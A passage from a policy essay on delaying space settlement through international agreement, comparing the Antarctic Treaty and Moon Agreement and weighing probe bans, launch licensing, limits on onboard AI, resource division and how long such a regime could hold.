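The long preparation for settlement makes an agreement easier to enforce. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill describes the United States and China as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains most in any single round by cheating, but the other can retaliate in the next. He suggests that each country could limit how many power stations it builds every year and watch whether the other does the same. They could treat solar collectors in space the same way. But a mass launch would be the last round, because the other side would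 have nothing left to withhold from the cheater. The agreement would therefore have to limit the industry and launchers needed for settlement, as well as forbid departure.

There may be less time to negotiate than governments assume. MacAskill thinks the people who could regulate large-scale expansion don't discuss it seriously, presumably because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that somebody will start building a Dyson swarm in 10 to 35 years.

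### Antarctica and the Moon

Governments have twice tried to keep a whole territory out of competition before anyone could exploit it.

| | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Moon Agreement, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Main bans | Military bases, nuclear explosions and new territorial claims; mining since 1998 | Owning land, or resources still in the ground, on the Moon or other bodies in the solar system |
| Members | More than 50 states, including the United States, Russia and China | 17 states, with none of those three |
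| Checks | Observers from the leading members may enter any station at any time | Members may visit one another's facilities after reasonable notice |
| Result | No known nuclear test or mine in over 60 years | Little effect on the countries most able to mine the Moon |

The Antarctic Treaty succeeded partly because no country had to give up a claim. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. The treaty froze them all, and nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. Some countries still prepared for the freeze to end. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base so that the first person born on the Antarctic mainland would be Argentine.

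In 1988 governments finished a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and a protocol banning mining replaced it. From 2048, any of the Antarctic Treaty's leading members can call a conference to review the ban. Stone cites Antarctica as an example of how expectations can change, since countries once wanted its minerals and now value its wildlife and research stations more.

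The countries gave up little by forbidding mining, though. Mining under kilometres of moving ice would have lost money, and inspectors could have found a mine and closed it. A delay would forbid space settlement, which might be worth vastly more and which nobody could reverse.

The Moon Agreement placed more demands on the countries that had rockets. It declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and promised an international system for sharing the benefits once mining was about to become feasible. American supporters of space settlement campaigned against it, led by the L5 Society, which had more than 10,000 members when it merged with another group, according to the Global Priorities Project. The United States never signed, and in 2015 it passed a law letting its companies own what they extract. *Star Wars*, from Common Wealth, a think tank that wants space to remain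 a commons, argues that until recently lawyers read even the Outer Space Treaty as forbidding all private appropriation.

Even if every state joined the Moon Agreement, it would not cover Proxima, because it applies only within the solar system. The two cases suggest that a delay should freeze rival claims rather than abolish them, and that governments should agree to the delay while nobody can profit from breaking it.

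### Narrower rules

A complete ban might be unnecessary or impossible to agree on. Four narrower rules would each allow some missions, and each would require inspectors to verify something different.

To enforce a ban on self-replicating probes, inspectors would have to establish that nothing on board could build a copy of the craft. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying couples, life support and a factory also counts as a self-replicating probe, so a literal ban would forbid every independent colony. A ban on uncrewed replicators would be narrower, but inspectors would have to find a machine that might weigh 30 grams. A fusion brake would be easier to find, because for a probe at half light speed it would weigh over 600 times as much as the replicator. A probe has to slow down to settle a nearby star, so inspectors could let scientific probes go after checking that they had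 no means of stopping, including a folded magnetic sail.

Licensing would cover all interstellar launches. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks few people would object at present. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also proposes building an international understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that would help prevent resource grabs in space.

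A licensing rule could exempt craft below a certain speed. At 300 kilometres a second, a craft would need more than 4,200 years to reach Proxima, so a limit set at that speed would allow missions like Voyager without a licence and still cover any ship fast enough to matter for settlement. Inspectors would have to know of every machine able to exceed the limit. Launch sites on Earth are convenient places to check, but only until somebody can build such a machine in space.

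Limits on the AI that a mission may carry would be the hardest to verify. Researchers have stored data in DNA at a density of 6 × 10^20 bits per gram. At that density, a model of 10 trillion bits, about the size of the AI in the earlier error-correction example, would weigh less than 20 billionths of a gram. Inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. They could count the chips on board, but the settlers could make more after landing. The settlers might not need to smuggle a model, because MacAskill expects the first machines at a new star to build radio telescopes and receive further instructions from home. Enforcers would therefore have to control the transmitters in the solar system as well as search the ship. Limits on the AI carried could make the voyage safer, but they would restrain the colony only if a monitor travelled with the settlers.

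Countries could also divide the resources before anyone leaves, which would reduce the reward for leaving early. Dividing the 4.1 billion galaxies equally would give each person alive today about half a galaxy. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), finm explains why waiting could spoil such a deal. People have to buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. Similarly, rivals might accept equal shares only while each fears that it will come last. Postponing every decision about space could therefore miss the best time to agree on how to divide it.

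*AI 2040 Plan A* divides space by giving everyone tradable tickets to parts of it, which some readers disputed. One doubted that the rich could buy most of the tickets, because there might not be enough money on Earth to make more than a small minority sell. The same reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that mutual tolerance had worked better than religious wars, and that the scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere. To enforce the division, inspectors would have to verify that each ship went only where its owners had a claim.

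### As long as the delay lasts

A delay of settlement needs the same worldwide enforcement as a ban on superintelligence, and each would fail without the other. A forbidden superintelligence could design the probes and run the industry that launched them, while a ship that escaped could take forbidden AI beyond the reach of inspectors. Both would also require inspections of chip factories, large power supplies and rocket launches.

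*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that countries would have to develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work before they could halt advanced AI worldwide. The halt might then last for decades while researchers learned how to continue safely. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. A settlement delay might have to last much longer. Forethought suggests waiting until the rules for its nightwatchmen are decided, and perhaps until civilisation is close to inventing everything it ever will.

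Suppose a regime had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of letting a launch through. It would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A regime good enough for an AI pause could therefore be far too weak for a long reflection.

The risk each year would also rise if industry in space kept growing during the wait. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* sees a similar problem in a plan that freezes AI but lets chip factories expand, because if the agreement collapsed, companies would have far more chips than before and AI would advance much faster. The commenter would rather reduce the number of factories, so that anyone who left the agreement would need as long as possible to catch up.

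Governments could apply the same idea to settlement by capping the total power supply of industry in space at, for example, 20 terawatts. A country that broke the cap would need about 42 doublings to reach the output of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. That would take roughly 24 years even at the pace they describe, so other countries would have time to notice and respond. But the cap would still leave enough power to launch a 20-kilogram probe in a few hours, and if the probe could copy itself, one would be enough to start settling the galaxy.
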